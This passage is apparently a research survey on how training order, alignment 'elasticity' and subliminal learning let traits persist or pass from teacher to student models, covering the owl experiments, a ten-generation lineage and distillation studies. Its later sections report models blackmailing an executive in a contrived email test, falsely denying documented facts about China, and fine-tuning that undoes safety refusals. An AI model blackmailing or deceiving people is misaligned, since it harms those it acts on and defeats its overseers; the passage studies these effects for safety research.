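These results favour recent text over early text, but some other skills benefit from early training. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares training on STACK, a set of abstract data, before, during and after ordinary language pretraining. Training on it first produced gains that lasted through later stages. Adding it during language pretraining gave smaller gains, and adding it afterwards gave no average improvement on question-answering tests.

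Specialised subject matter follows a similar pattern. In experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, mixing 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs into pretraining and then fine-tuning on the same material gave better results than using the material only for fine-tuning. The improvement in prediction error was small, from 0.8% for chemistry to 2.0% for music, but it remained when the fine-tuning data also included general text. When only 30 million tokens of music were used, however, introducing them late in a long pretraining run worked better than repeating them from the start.

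These findings may differ because later training uses some early lessons and not others. A model that learns the structure of music early can build on it each time more music appears. Ordinary web text gives a model little practice at refusing harmful requests, so that tendency fades unless it was learned recently. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly. If it is right, a developer should worry more about an early fault that the model would keep using in later training.

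Model size may also matter. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) warns that in small-scale experiments, a model trained on one kind of text and then another may not retain what it learned first. It attributes this to a limited ability to reconcile the differences between the two kinds of text at that scale. If so, Lu and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models might forget early text more readily than the large models that developers release.

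### The elasticity argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Peking University, offers a theory of why models tend to lose what they learn in alignment, the post-training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. It argues that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

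1. Predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store it, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict better lowers the average number of bits.
2. A model of limited size can't record everything, so it has to compromise between its datasets. Ji and colleagues assume that each dataset counts in proportion to its size. If D₁ is the pretraining data and D₂ the alignment data, the model fits the mixture (|D₁|·p₁ + |D₂|·p₂) / (|D₁| + |D₂|), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities in each dataset.
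3. Further fine-tuning adds a third dataset, much smaller than D₂. The model now compresses both of the older datasets less well. Ji and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that its fit to the alignment data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor of roughly |D₁|/|D₂|.

For example, if pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment a billion, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on them applies the same force to both, and the stiffer one stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness.

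The theory predicts two effects, resistance and rebound. Resistance means a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour, so training it away from that behaviour is harder than training it back. Rebound means that the further alignment has moved a model, the faster it returns when trained in the opposite direction.

To test resistance, the team saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The earlier checkpoints' answers may also have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss even if the models had no tendency to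 return to their pretrained behaviour.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first set started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. Rebound was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These results show that the fine-tuning was easy to reverse. They are weaker evidence that the models were returning to their pretrained state, because the team scored how safe or positive the answers were, not how close the models had come to that state. Ji and colleagues also note that they had not tested elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

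Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later measured that closeness in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* and found that it depends on the choice of examples. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen in different ways from the same dataset. Some sets contained the examples that called for the largest changes to the weights, and others contained examples that called for moderate changes. The large-change examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions. In one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded 2.1% of the time before this training, 18.4% after training on the large-change examples, and 5.8% after training on the moderate ones.

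This supports the idea of a pull towards pretraining, but it also shows that the size of a dataset doesn't determine the strength of the pull. Bach and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of this pull in the direction of the weight changes and found only modest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.41, in the final layer.

The larger problem with using elasticity as a theory of early lessons is that its formula, like the Pólya urn, depends on the sizes of the datasets but not their order. Two experiments contradict this. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, two models with the same dataset sizes responded differently to later training, and in the charter experiment, 164 examples overrode 190 million tokens. The theory does fit the finding that a fixed amount of safety text has less effect as pretraining grows. Elasticity helps explain why a small amount of training is often fragile, but it gives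 no reason to expect a small early change to outlast a small late one.

### Two routes to the same setting

If training is path-dependent, two models could end with the same settings and still differ because they reached them by different routes. Physicists call this hysteresis. An iron bar, for example, can stay magnetised after someone switches off the field that magnetised it.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) looked for hysteresis in DPO by varying β, which scales how strongly the preference pairs count in the DPO formula. Pollanen treats a higher β as more pressure to fit the preferences, although in the usual derivation of DPO a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. One group of Mistral-7B models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then for 200 at β = 0.01.

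Both routes ended at the same setting, but the resulting models scored differently on logic. A positive score means the model gives correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones. Over five random seeds (starting points for the randomness in training), the direct route averaged +0.29 and the indirect route −0.12.

The statistical evidence is weak. A paired t-test gives p = 0.032, but it assumes that the differences between pairs follow a bell curve, and five pairs are too few to check this. A Wilcoxon test, which doesn't need that assumption, gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs. Every seed moved in the same direction, but the experiment was too small for this test to reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Pollanen also ran the t-test on two other abilities, producing a format and resisting false claims, and got p-values of 0.021 and 0.109. After a standard correction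 for three comparisons, none of the three results would be significant.

The logic score averages only three questions. In a separate run at β = 0.01, one scored +2.38 and the other two scored negative, so a single question can determine the sign of the average.

Another problem with the design is that the indirect route had twice as many training steps, which alone might have lowered the scores. A third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have settled this. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it doesn't by itself establish that an earlier setting still affects a model after the setting is changed.

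### Evidence that training follows the same broad course

Other studies found that models go through similar stages of learning even when the details of their training differ. These results are closer to the low path dependence that Hebbar and Hubinger described, in which early differences are weak predictors of the finished model.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At first, the probabilities the models gave to words mostly reflected how common each word was. They then reflected common pairs of words, and later longer sequences. This order was the same across random seeds, two training datasets and three types of network. In one set of 18 small models, the predictions of any two had a correlation of at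 least 0.93 from the 80th training step onwards.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens in different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted the text by measures such as word frequency or verb variety. They then used 14 measurements of the weights to divide training into phases. The models went through the same phases in the same sequence, and the order of the data mainly changed how long they spent in each.

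Even so, order had some effect. In a test on a small model, starting with the text that had the least varied verbs improved accuracy on some benchmarks, and reversing the order removed much of this gain. Order affected training stability less in larger models, which is some reason to expect data order to matter less at the scale of released models.

These findings are compatible with the experiments in which early differences survived, because the two measure different things. Two models can predict nearly every word alike and still choose differently when a question includes a way to avoid being shut down. Such questions make up a tiny part of ordinary text, so a difference on them would hardly change a correlation over thousands of words. Michaelov and colleagues' results therefore count against the idea that early accidents change the course of language learning as a whole, but they don't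 show whether a particular preference or a readiness to refuse persists.

The distinction also affects how much a single training run can show. Tice and colleagues cite Michaelov's work on the stability of training across seeds as some support for training only one model per condition. That stability concerns broad learning and may not hold for narrower traits. Pollanen found that, near some values of β, changing only the random seed could turn a positive logic score negative. The surprising result for the model trained on text about misbehaving AI needs to be tested over several runs before anyone builds a theory on it.

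## Experiments on hidden signals in training data, over one generation and ten

A new model can acquire an unwanted trait from training data written by a model that had the trait, even if it starts from clean weights and the developer removes every mention of the trait from the data. This effect is called subliminal learning.

### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and the journal *Nature* published the work in 2026. Their main experiment has five steps:

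1. Give a copy of a language model a trait, either through a system prompt such as "You love owls" or through fine-tuning. This copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the system prompt.
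5. Ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The filter removed between 23% and 38% of the answers, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The students named the teacher's animal more often than both the original model and students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replicated the experiment, and one student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

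Students can pick up more serious traits in the same way. Cloud and colleagues took a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and had it write out step-by-step reasoning. They kept only examples with correct answers and harmless-looking reasoning. Students trained on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

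Hints that the filters missed probably don't explain how the preference spread. Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and had language models search the data for signs of the trait, but neither method found it reliably. Better evidence is that numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano passed the preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a Qwen2.5 model. If the numbers contained a hint that any reader could understand, both students should have picked it up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

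The risk is therefore greatest between closely related models, such as successive assistants that a developer builds from one base model.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher. If the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any data, the step cannot make the student worse by the measure the teacher was trained to improve. For example, if the teacher learned to like owls, imitating its numbers moves the student toward liking owls or leaves its preference unchanged.

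Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in symbols. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J record how strongly each output on the training prompts responds to each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that narrows this gap changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. Multiplying that step by the teacher's change shows whether the two point the same way:

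Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square is never negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student start with the same two weights, and learning to like owls raises the teacher's weights by 3 and 1. On the number task, the output rises by 1 for each unit added to the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second, so the teacher's output shifts by 3 − 1 = 2. Training the student to match this shift changes its weights in proportion to (2, −2). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the step as a whole still points toward the teacher, because its dot product with the teacher's change is positive: 3 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 4. For a student with different starting weights, the output might instead fall with the first weight and rise with the second. Training it to match the same shift would then change its weights in proportion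 to (−2, 2), and the dot product would be −4, so the step would point away from the owl preference.

The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied the full training process in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% by guessing.

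On 78% of the training steps, imitating the teacher also pushed the students toward recognising digits. The push was very weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075 between the direction of imitation and the direction that would improve digit recognition, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. A slight bias can therefore have a large effect if it continues for long enough.

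A shared starting point makes inheritance possible, but the theorem does not determine how strong it will be. There may be no effect, since JΔ is zero if the training outputs do not respond to the teacher's change. Zhang and Chen taught small networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals. Students copied the teachers' outputs on digits only. Students using a narrow network with one hidden layer picked up about 41% of the confusion, while those using two convolutional networks picked up almost none.

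### The argument about low-rank training

Much of the dispute over the cause concerns how researchers train the student. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + (α/r)BA, where the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α controls the size of the addition. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

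Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students at many LoRA ranks, on 10,000 examples each. Subliminal learning was strongest at a middle rank, 8 for cats and 64 for owls, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They concluded that it is an artifact of LoRA. If they were right, it would matter little to developers who fine-tune all the weights.

However, they had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, and low ranks need a higher one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The effect was now strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also passed on the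 preference strongly.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how freely the student can fit its data. A student with few adjustable numbers, or with many different examples to fit, can't easily memorise the examples, so it has to learn a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as becoming more like the owl-loving teacher. In support of this, they found that penalising large weight changes made the effect appear at high ranks where it had been almost absent. The effect was also weaker in high-rank students trained for 40 passes over the same 10,000 examples than in those trained for two passes over 25,800 different ones.

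The learning rates were chosen to give the strongest effect, so the figures show what can happen rather than what usually happens. They still refute the claim that the effect needs LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also reports that fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher generated cats more often than the original model. Half a million examples is not unusual. Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained on several times as many, although they came from teachers unrelated to it.

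Nief and colleagues also found that the preference largely disappears if the system prompt in testing differs from the one in training, and this finding has held up better. The student that named the wolf 50.4% of the time was trained and tested under Qwen's default system prompt. When tested with an empty system prompt, it named the wolf 12.9% of the time. Another student, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's. When Nief and colleagues switched on the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect remained.

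### A direction inside the model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of what the student learns. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers can push the model toward a behaviour, such as praising owls, by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations.

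Blank and colleagues measured how the owl prompt changed the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning changed the student's. As training went on, the student's change came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. They then tested whether this direction caused the effect:

- They left the system prompt in place but removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the preference.
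- They removed the system prompt and added the direction instead. Students trained on the resulting numbers did acquire the preference.
- They reversed the student's own change along its learned direction, which removed more than half of the preference.

The first two results are strong evidence that the direction matters when the teacher writes the data. In the third, part of the preference remained, so something else in the student may also contribute to it.

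On this account, adding an owl vector makes a model talk about owls, but it also changes the model's other outputs in ways unrelated to owls and specific to that model. The numbers contain traces of these changes. A student with the same weights can reproduce these traces by learning the vector, which also gives it the liking for owls. A different model would need another vector to produce the same numbers, so it learns nothing about owls. This fits the finding that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly compares the teacher to a random network whose link between owls and numbers is arbitrary but shared by any student with the same starting weights.

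The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the better a steering vector worked on the original model, the more of the preference the student acquired, with a correlation of 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering had no effect and the students acquired no preference.

Blank and colleagues found the effect only with low-rank training, but Feng and colleagues have since superseded that finding using larger datasets. If the student is learning a vector, that would naturally explain why it needs so much data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the task as recovering a direction from very noisy evidence, because a single list of numbers contains almost no information about that direction.

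### Weak correlations in ordinary text

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced hidden effects without having a teacher write anything. They started from an existing set of preference pairs, each with a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. They scored each pair by how much a system prompt s, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, would strengthen a model's preference for r⁺:

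score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)].

A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs, without the system prompt, answered in Spanish even though the pairs contained no Spanish. The same method could give a student a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler.

The explanation rests on a mathematical simplification. Aden-Ali and colleagues represent a system prompt as one vector, φ(s), and a prompt with its response as another, ψ(p, r). The logarithm of the response's probability is then approximately the product of the two:

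log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r).

The Spanish instruction moves the model from φ(no instruction) to φ(s). Most training examples have nothing to do with Spanish, but each points very slightly toward this change or away from it. Training on thousands of examples that point toward it can move the student as if someone had given it the instruction.

Unlike the hidden effects from number sequences, those from this method can also cross from one model family to another. In lecture notes on the work, Syla and Li (2026) explain this by assuming that different models represent prompts and responses in roughly the same way, so that they share ψ. This assumption is plausible for ordinary language, but Aden-Ali and colleagues suspect that it fails for lists of random numbers, which would explain why Cloud and colleagues needed a shared base model.

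In both the steering-vector and log-linear accounts, a system prompt pushes a model in one direction, and data produced or selected under that prompt pushes the student the same way. The accounts differ mainly in whether the push works through quirks of a single model or through features of language that many models share, and both could happen. Because the most effective pairs were selected deliberately, the result does not show how often ordinary data would have such an effect by accident. It may also be possible to detect a hidden effect of this kind, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that recovered prompts reflecting the hidden trait from data selected in this way.

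### Ten generations of owls

All these experiments cover a single handover from teacher to student. Vo and colleagues repeated the handover ten times in each of three lineages, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and rank-16 LoRA. They trained each original teacher on 90 short answers that praised owls. The teacher then wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists, and a filter kept only those containing nothing but digits, spaces and simple punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining lists, and that copy wrote the numbers for the next generation.

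Every generation started from the same base model, not from the previous generation's weights, so any inherited trait had to come through the training data. Only the original teachers trained on text about owls, which makes this experiment different from training repeatedly on text that displays the trait openly.

The team asked every model 20 questions, three times each. Every question asked the model to choose an animal, and the team counted the answers that mentioned an owl. A human rater agreed with the count on all 340 answers in an audit. None of the base model's 300 answers mentioned an owl.

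| Generation | Answers that mention an owl | Internal measure, compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | about 75% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Owl mentions fell most at the first handover, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, their retention factor averaged about 0.90 per generation and seemed to rise, from 0.86 over generations one to five to 0.93 over generations five to ten.

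### The probe and its slow decline

The internal measure, or probe, compares activations in the student with those in the base model. To build it, Vo and colleagues recorded how owl training had shifted each original teacher's activations on a separate set of 20 questions. To score one lineage, they took the shifts of the other two lineages' teachers, added them together and scaled the result to length one. Calling this direction v, a model's score on a question is

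score = v · (h_model − h_base),

where h stands for the activations at the last token of the question. The score shows how far the model has moved from the base in the direction that owl training moved the other teachers. Leaving out the lineage's own teacher ensures that the probe doesn't simply pick up an accident of that teacher's training.

At layer 24 of 28, the tenth-generation models kept 57.5% of their teachers' probe scores, while their rate of owl mentions was only 21.1%. The probe measures a distance, whereas the mention rate counts how often the model picks the owl over every other answer, so a modest drop in the internal tendency towards owls could cause a large fall in mentions. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the trait was fading faster in behaviour than inside the model.

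The decline in the probe's score fits a power law, in which the score in generation k is proportional to k^(−0.11), so the score falls by about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. A curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 of the teacher's score for the next three generations, and the measured values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575.

Under a power law, the retention factor keeps rising toward one. If that continued, the score would still be about 45% of the teacher's after 100 generations. If the factor instead stayed at 0.985, its average over the last five handovers, the score would be about 15% of the teacher's. Ten generations are too few to tell which forecast is right.

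The behavioural results are even less certain. A curve that levels off at 23% fits the owl mentions slightly better than one that falls steadily to zero, but Vo and colleagues treat levelling off only as a possibility. No generation after the original teacher received new text about owls, so a lasting level would mean that the retention factor reaches one once the trait is weak enough.

### Present inside the model but absent from its answers

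Vo and colleagues trained every generation with Qwen's default system prompt. When they replaced it with an empty one, the tenth-generation models no longer mentioned owls in any of their 180 answers, but the probe score stayed positive, at about 30% of its value with the default prompt. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, three of 180 answers mentioned owls.

With the empty prompt, the original teachers mentioned owls in at least 75% of answers, but the first-generation students did so in only two of 180. The preference had therefore almost disappeared under that prompt by the first generation, rather than fading gradually down the lineage. Nief and colleagues' results suggest a likely explanation, which is that students that learn a preference from numbers under one system prompt tend to show it only under that prompt.

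A positive probe score alone is weak evidence. Vo and colleagues built a decoy direction from two sets of questions about dolphins, with no contrast between owls and anything else, and the tenth-generation models scored positive on that too. They also ran a lineage whose teacher had the owl preference but wrote so much text among its numbers that only 444 of its 30,000 answers passed the filter. Under the default prompt, its students scored 15% to 18% of their teacher's value, though the preference had not carried over to their behaviour. Under the empty prompt, both these students and students trained on numbers from a model that never had the preference scored close to zero.

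The steering test gives better evidence that the tenth-generation students' weights still held something specific to owls. Vo and colleagues took the shift in a tenth-generation student's activations under the default prompt and added it to the untouched base model. At the highest strength they report, the base model mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% with the empty one. The same procedure produced no mentions of owls with a student from the lineage with 444 examples or from the lineage that had never had the preference.

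The test does not show that the weaker activity under the empty prompt could by itself make a model mention owls, because the added shift was roughly seven times as large as the student's own movement in the owl direction under that prompt. When the added shift was halved, the base model mentioned owls in at most 8% of answers.

A developer should test an inherited model under both the system prompt it saw in training and the one users will get. The probe would be harder to use because building it requires the original teachers. The shift between a student and its base can be measured without a teacher, and steering with it restored the preference for owls. But a developer who didn't suspect that preference would still have to recognise it in the steered model's answers.

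### How far the owl result applies

Vo and colleagues fixed the random seed for one of the three lineages in advance and chose the other two because a large share of those teachers' answers passed the filter. Eight teachers trained with the same recipe all mentioned owls in every test answer, but between 1.5% and 96.5% of their number lists passed. The three lineages are therefore not a random sample, and their decay rates describe cases in which the handover worked rather than what an average teacher would produce.

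The hidden signal has much less effect when little data survives filtering. When the team cut one successful lineage's data to 444 examples, owl mentions in the first student fell from 36.7% to 3.9% on an earlier set of questions. A filter can therefore protect the next model just by leaving it few examples to learn from, even if those examples still carry the signal.

The experiment also tested only one harmless preference, in one 7-billion-parameter model, with one type of low-rank training. In two attempts with larger LoRA additions, the first-generation students mentioned owls in 1.7% and 0% of answers. But the teachers in those attempts had mentioned owls in so many of their number lists that the filter removed 85% and 94% of the data, so the low rates may have little to do with the size of the additions.

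Real lineages could keep a hidden trait for longer than the models in this experiment, or lose it sooner. Each generation here restarted from the base model and had to learn the preference again, whereas a developer who copies weights would pass it on directly. But all ten students shared their teacher's base, the condition that most favours inheritance through numbers, and each trained only on its predecessor's output. Developers usually mix data from many sources, and Vo and colleagues leave open whether a hidden trait would survive this.

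## Experiments on traits inherited from a teacher model

Developers often train models on another model's answers to ordinary requests, but seldom on lists of numbers. The teacher may also come from a different family, with different starting weights. Experiments in 2026 found that traits can pass to the student this way too, and that deleting the answers that seem to transmit a trait often doesn't prevent this.

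Much of this evidence comes from informal online reports in which other language models (automated raters) scored the outputs. These raters make mistakes, but comparisons between models can still be fair if the rater makes the same mistakes on each one.

### How much of Gemini's behaviour comes from fine-tuning

In June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported an experiment on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team took pretrained versions of both models and gave them Gemini's supervised fine-tuning, but no later training such as reinforcement learning. It then compared these SFT-only models with the production models on four kinds of test:

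- In alignment dilemmas, a rater judged how often the model made the wrong choice and how often it noticed that it was in a test.
- In safety tests, the team measured how often the model refused harmless requests that look harmful, and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones.
- In a coding task, the model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a script that it could not edit, and a rater checked whether it cheated.
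- On 50,000 anonymised prompts from free users of Google's AI Studio, raters looked for a range of unwanted behaviours.

The SFT-only models scored much like the production models throughout. The team had not expected this and warned against assuming that the same holds for other developers' models or for future versions of Gemini. It also noted that many of the behaviours raters reported in the user prompts were probably false alarms, which affect both sets of models alike and so could hide a real difference between them.

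Despite this result, a later model can still acquire a behaviour that its teacher learned through reinforcement learning if it is fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. The team considers this an easier way to pass the behaviour on.

### Swapping the teacher

In another update that month, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for the source of three traits in the SFT-only version of Gemini 3 Flash:

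- **Date confusion** is doubt that the year is really 2026. The test asks the model to summarise 800 documents dated 2026, and the score is the share of answers that express such doubt.
- **Blackmail** comes from a contrived test in which the model handles a company's email and finds messages about an executive's affair, which it could use as leverage. The score is the share of runs in which it does so.
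- **Negative emotion** is the distress a model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. A rater scores the intensity from 0 to 10.

Engels and Nanda swapped parts between a training pipeline that produces the traits and one that doesn't. The fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash had all three traits, and the fine-tuned Olmo 3 did not. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and collected four sets of answers. One set was the original answers from that data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 each wrote one of the others. Engels and Nanda then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately.

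All four students had the same starting weights and prompts, so any difference between them came from the answers or from chance. The student that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion and blackmail, while the student that learned from Olmo's data did not. Across the three new teachers, students of higher-scoring teachers tended to score higher on these two traits.

The students showed less date confusion than their teachers but committed blackmail more often. This doesn't show that blackmail would keep growing over several generations, because the experiment covers only one handover from teacher to student, and the students' own pretraining may have contributed to the increase.

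Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts with Olmo's, and changing the teacher made little further difference. Engels and Nanda suspect that either Olmo's prompts lack something relevant or some of Gemini's lead to frustrated answers, but they did not investigate. Pretraining also seems to matter, since Gemini's base model expressed more negative emotion than Olmo's after both were fine-tuned on the same Olmo data.

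Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it is not capable enough, since it almost never noticed the opportunity. The comparison between Gemini students is more informative, because the one trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others but was the least likely to resort to blackmail after noticing. Its lower blackmail rate therefore probably reflects a change in the model's tendencies, as well as any loss of ability.

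### Why replacing answers works when deleting them fails

The team next mixed the two sets of answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. Blackmail varied more, and a smaller share seemed enough to produce it.

The team then chose prompts by content. For date confusion, it selected the 734 prompts (7.3%) on which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it selected the 540 prompts (5.4%) on which either answer involved role-play. It trained a student on each of four combinations, and both traits showed the same pattern of results.

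| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Appears |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Disappears |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Remains, almost unchanged |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Remains absent |

A made-up example shows how all four results can be true at once. Suppose each answer pushes the student toward blackmail or away from it, and the trait appears when the total push exceeds 5. Gemini's answers contribute 6 on the role-play prompts and another 6 on all other prompts. Olmo's answers contribute −4 on the role-play prompts and 0 on all others.

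When Gemini answers every prompt, the total is 12. Deleting the role-play prompts lowers it to 6, which is still above the threshold. Replacing Gemini's role-play answers with Olmo's instead lowers it to 6 − 4 = 2, and the trait disappears. If Gemini answers only the role-play prompts and Olmo answers the rest, the total is 6 + 0 = 6 and the trait appears. If the role-play prompts are deleted and Olmo answers the rest, the total is 0.

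Deletion fails in this example because the remaining answers are enough to produce the trait. A student that saw no role-play during fine-tuning responds to role-play situations using what it learned from Gemini's other answers. Olmo's answers teach it to respond differently in those situations. Engels and Nanda describe the trait as leaking in from neighbouring examples to fill the gap.

For the same reason, a developer can miss the cause of a trait. Standard methods for tracing behaviour to training data estimate how the model would behave without a few of the examples. If many groups of examples can each produce the trait alone, the estimated effect of removing any one group is close to zero, even though the groups together are the whole cause.

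Engels and Nanda think that Gemini resorts to blackmail because it tends to play along with a role, and that the student inherits this tendency. Their other tests suggest that role-play is only one of several sources. Almost every group of prompts they tried affected blackmail, including prompts where a model refused or suggested that it might be in a simulation. Gemini's answers to 89 safety prompts, under 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate when all the other answers came from Olmo's data. Date confusion had a more specific source, the prompts with dates. No other group affected it more than its size would predict.

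### A replication with open models

Arthur Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, repeated the approach with models that anyone can download. He did the work independently of any employer, although his website lists earlier research with Engels and Nanda. In the experiment on negative emotion, generating the answers cost about $3 and training the student cost about $30, so other researchers could check the results cheaply.

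Each teacher answered 20,000 prompts drawn in the same proportions as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Conmy then used low-rank adaptation to train a student from a different model family on the answers. The table gives his results for two of the traits.

| | Blackmail | False denials about China |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gemma 4 31B: about 100% | Qwen3.5 9B: about 44% |
| Student before training | Nemotron 3 Super: 4.7% | Llama 3.2 3B: about 1% |
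| Student after training | 25.8% | over 30% |
| After deleting related examples | 26.2% | about 35% |
| With another model's answers on related prompts | 8.7% | about 5% |

The blackmail test used a version of the scenario in which the model's goal of serving American interests conflicts with the company's plans. The rise from 4.7% to 25.8% is too large to be explained by chance in which test runs Conmy sampled, and it appeared in all three of his training runs, with rates from 21% to 31%. Without the conflict between goals, hardly any blackmail passed to the student.

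Conmy found that 844 of the prompts (4.2%) seemed to involve role-play. Deleting them had no effect. When he instead replaced Gemma's answers to them with answers from Qwen3.5 9B, which commits blackmail in only 2% of runs, the student's blackmail rate fell to 8.7%. This undid about four-fifths of the increase that training on Gemma's answers had caused.

For the China experiment, Conmy used 90 questions from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs. Conmy measured the share of documented facts that a model actively denied, so refusals to answer did not count as denials.

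A classifier found only four examples on sensitive Chinese topics among the 20,000. After Conmy deleted them, the student still denied about 35% of the facts. Conmy mentions follow-up work suggesting that the denials may come from training on answers about politics in general.

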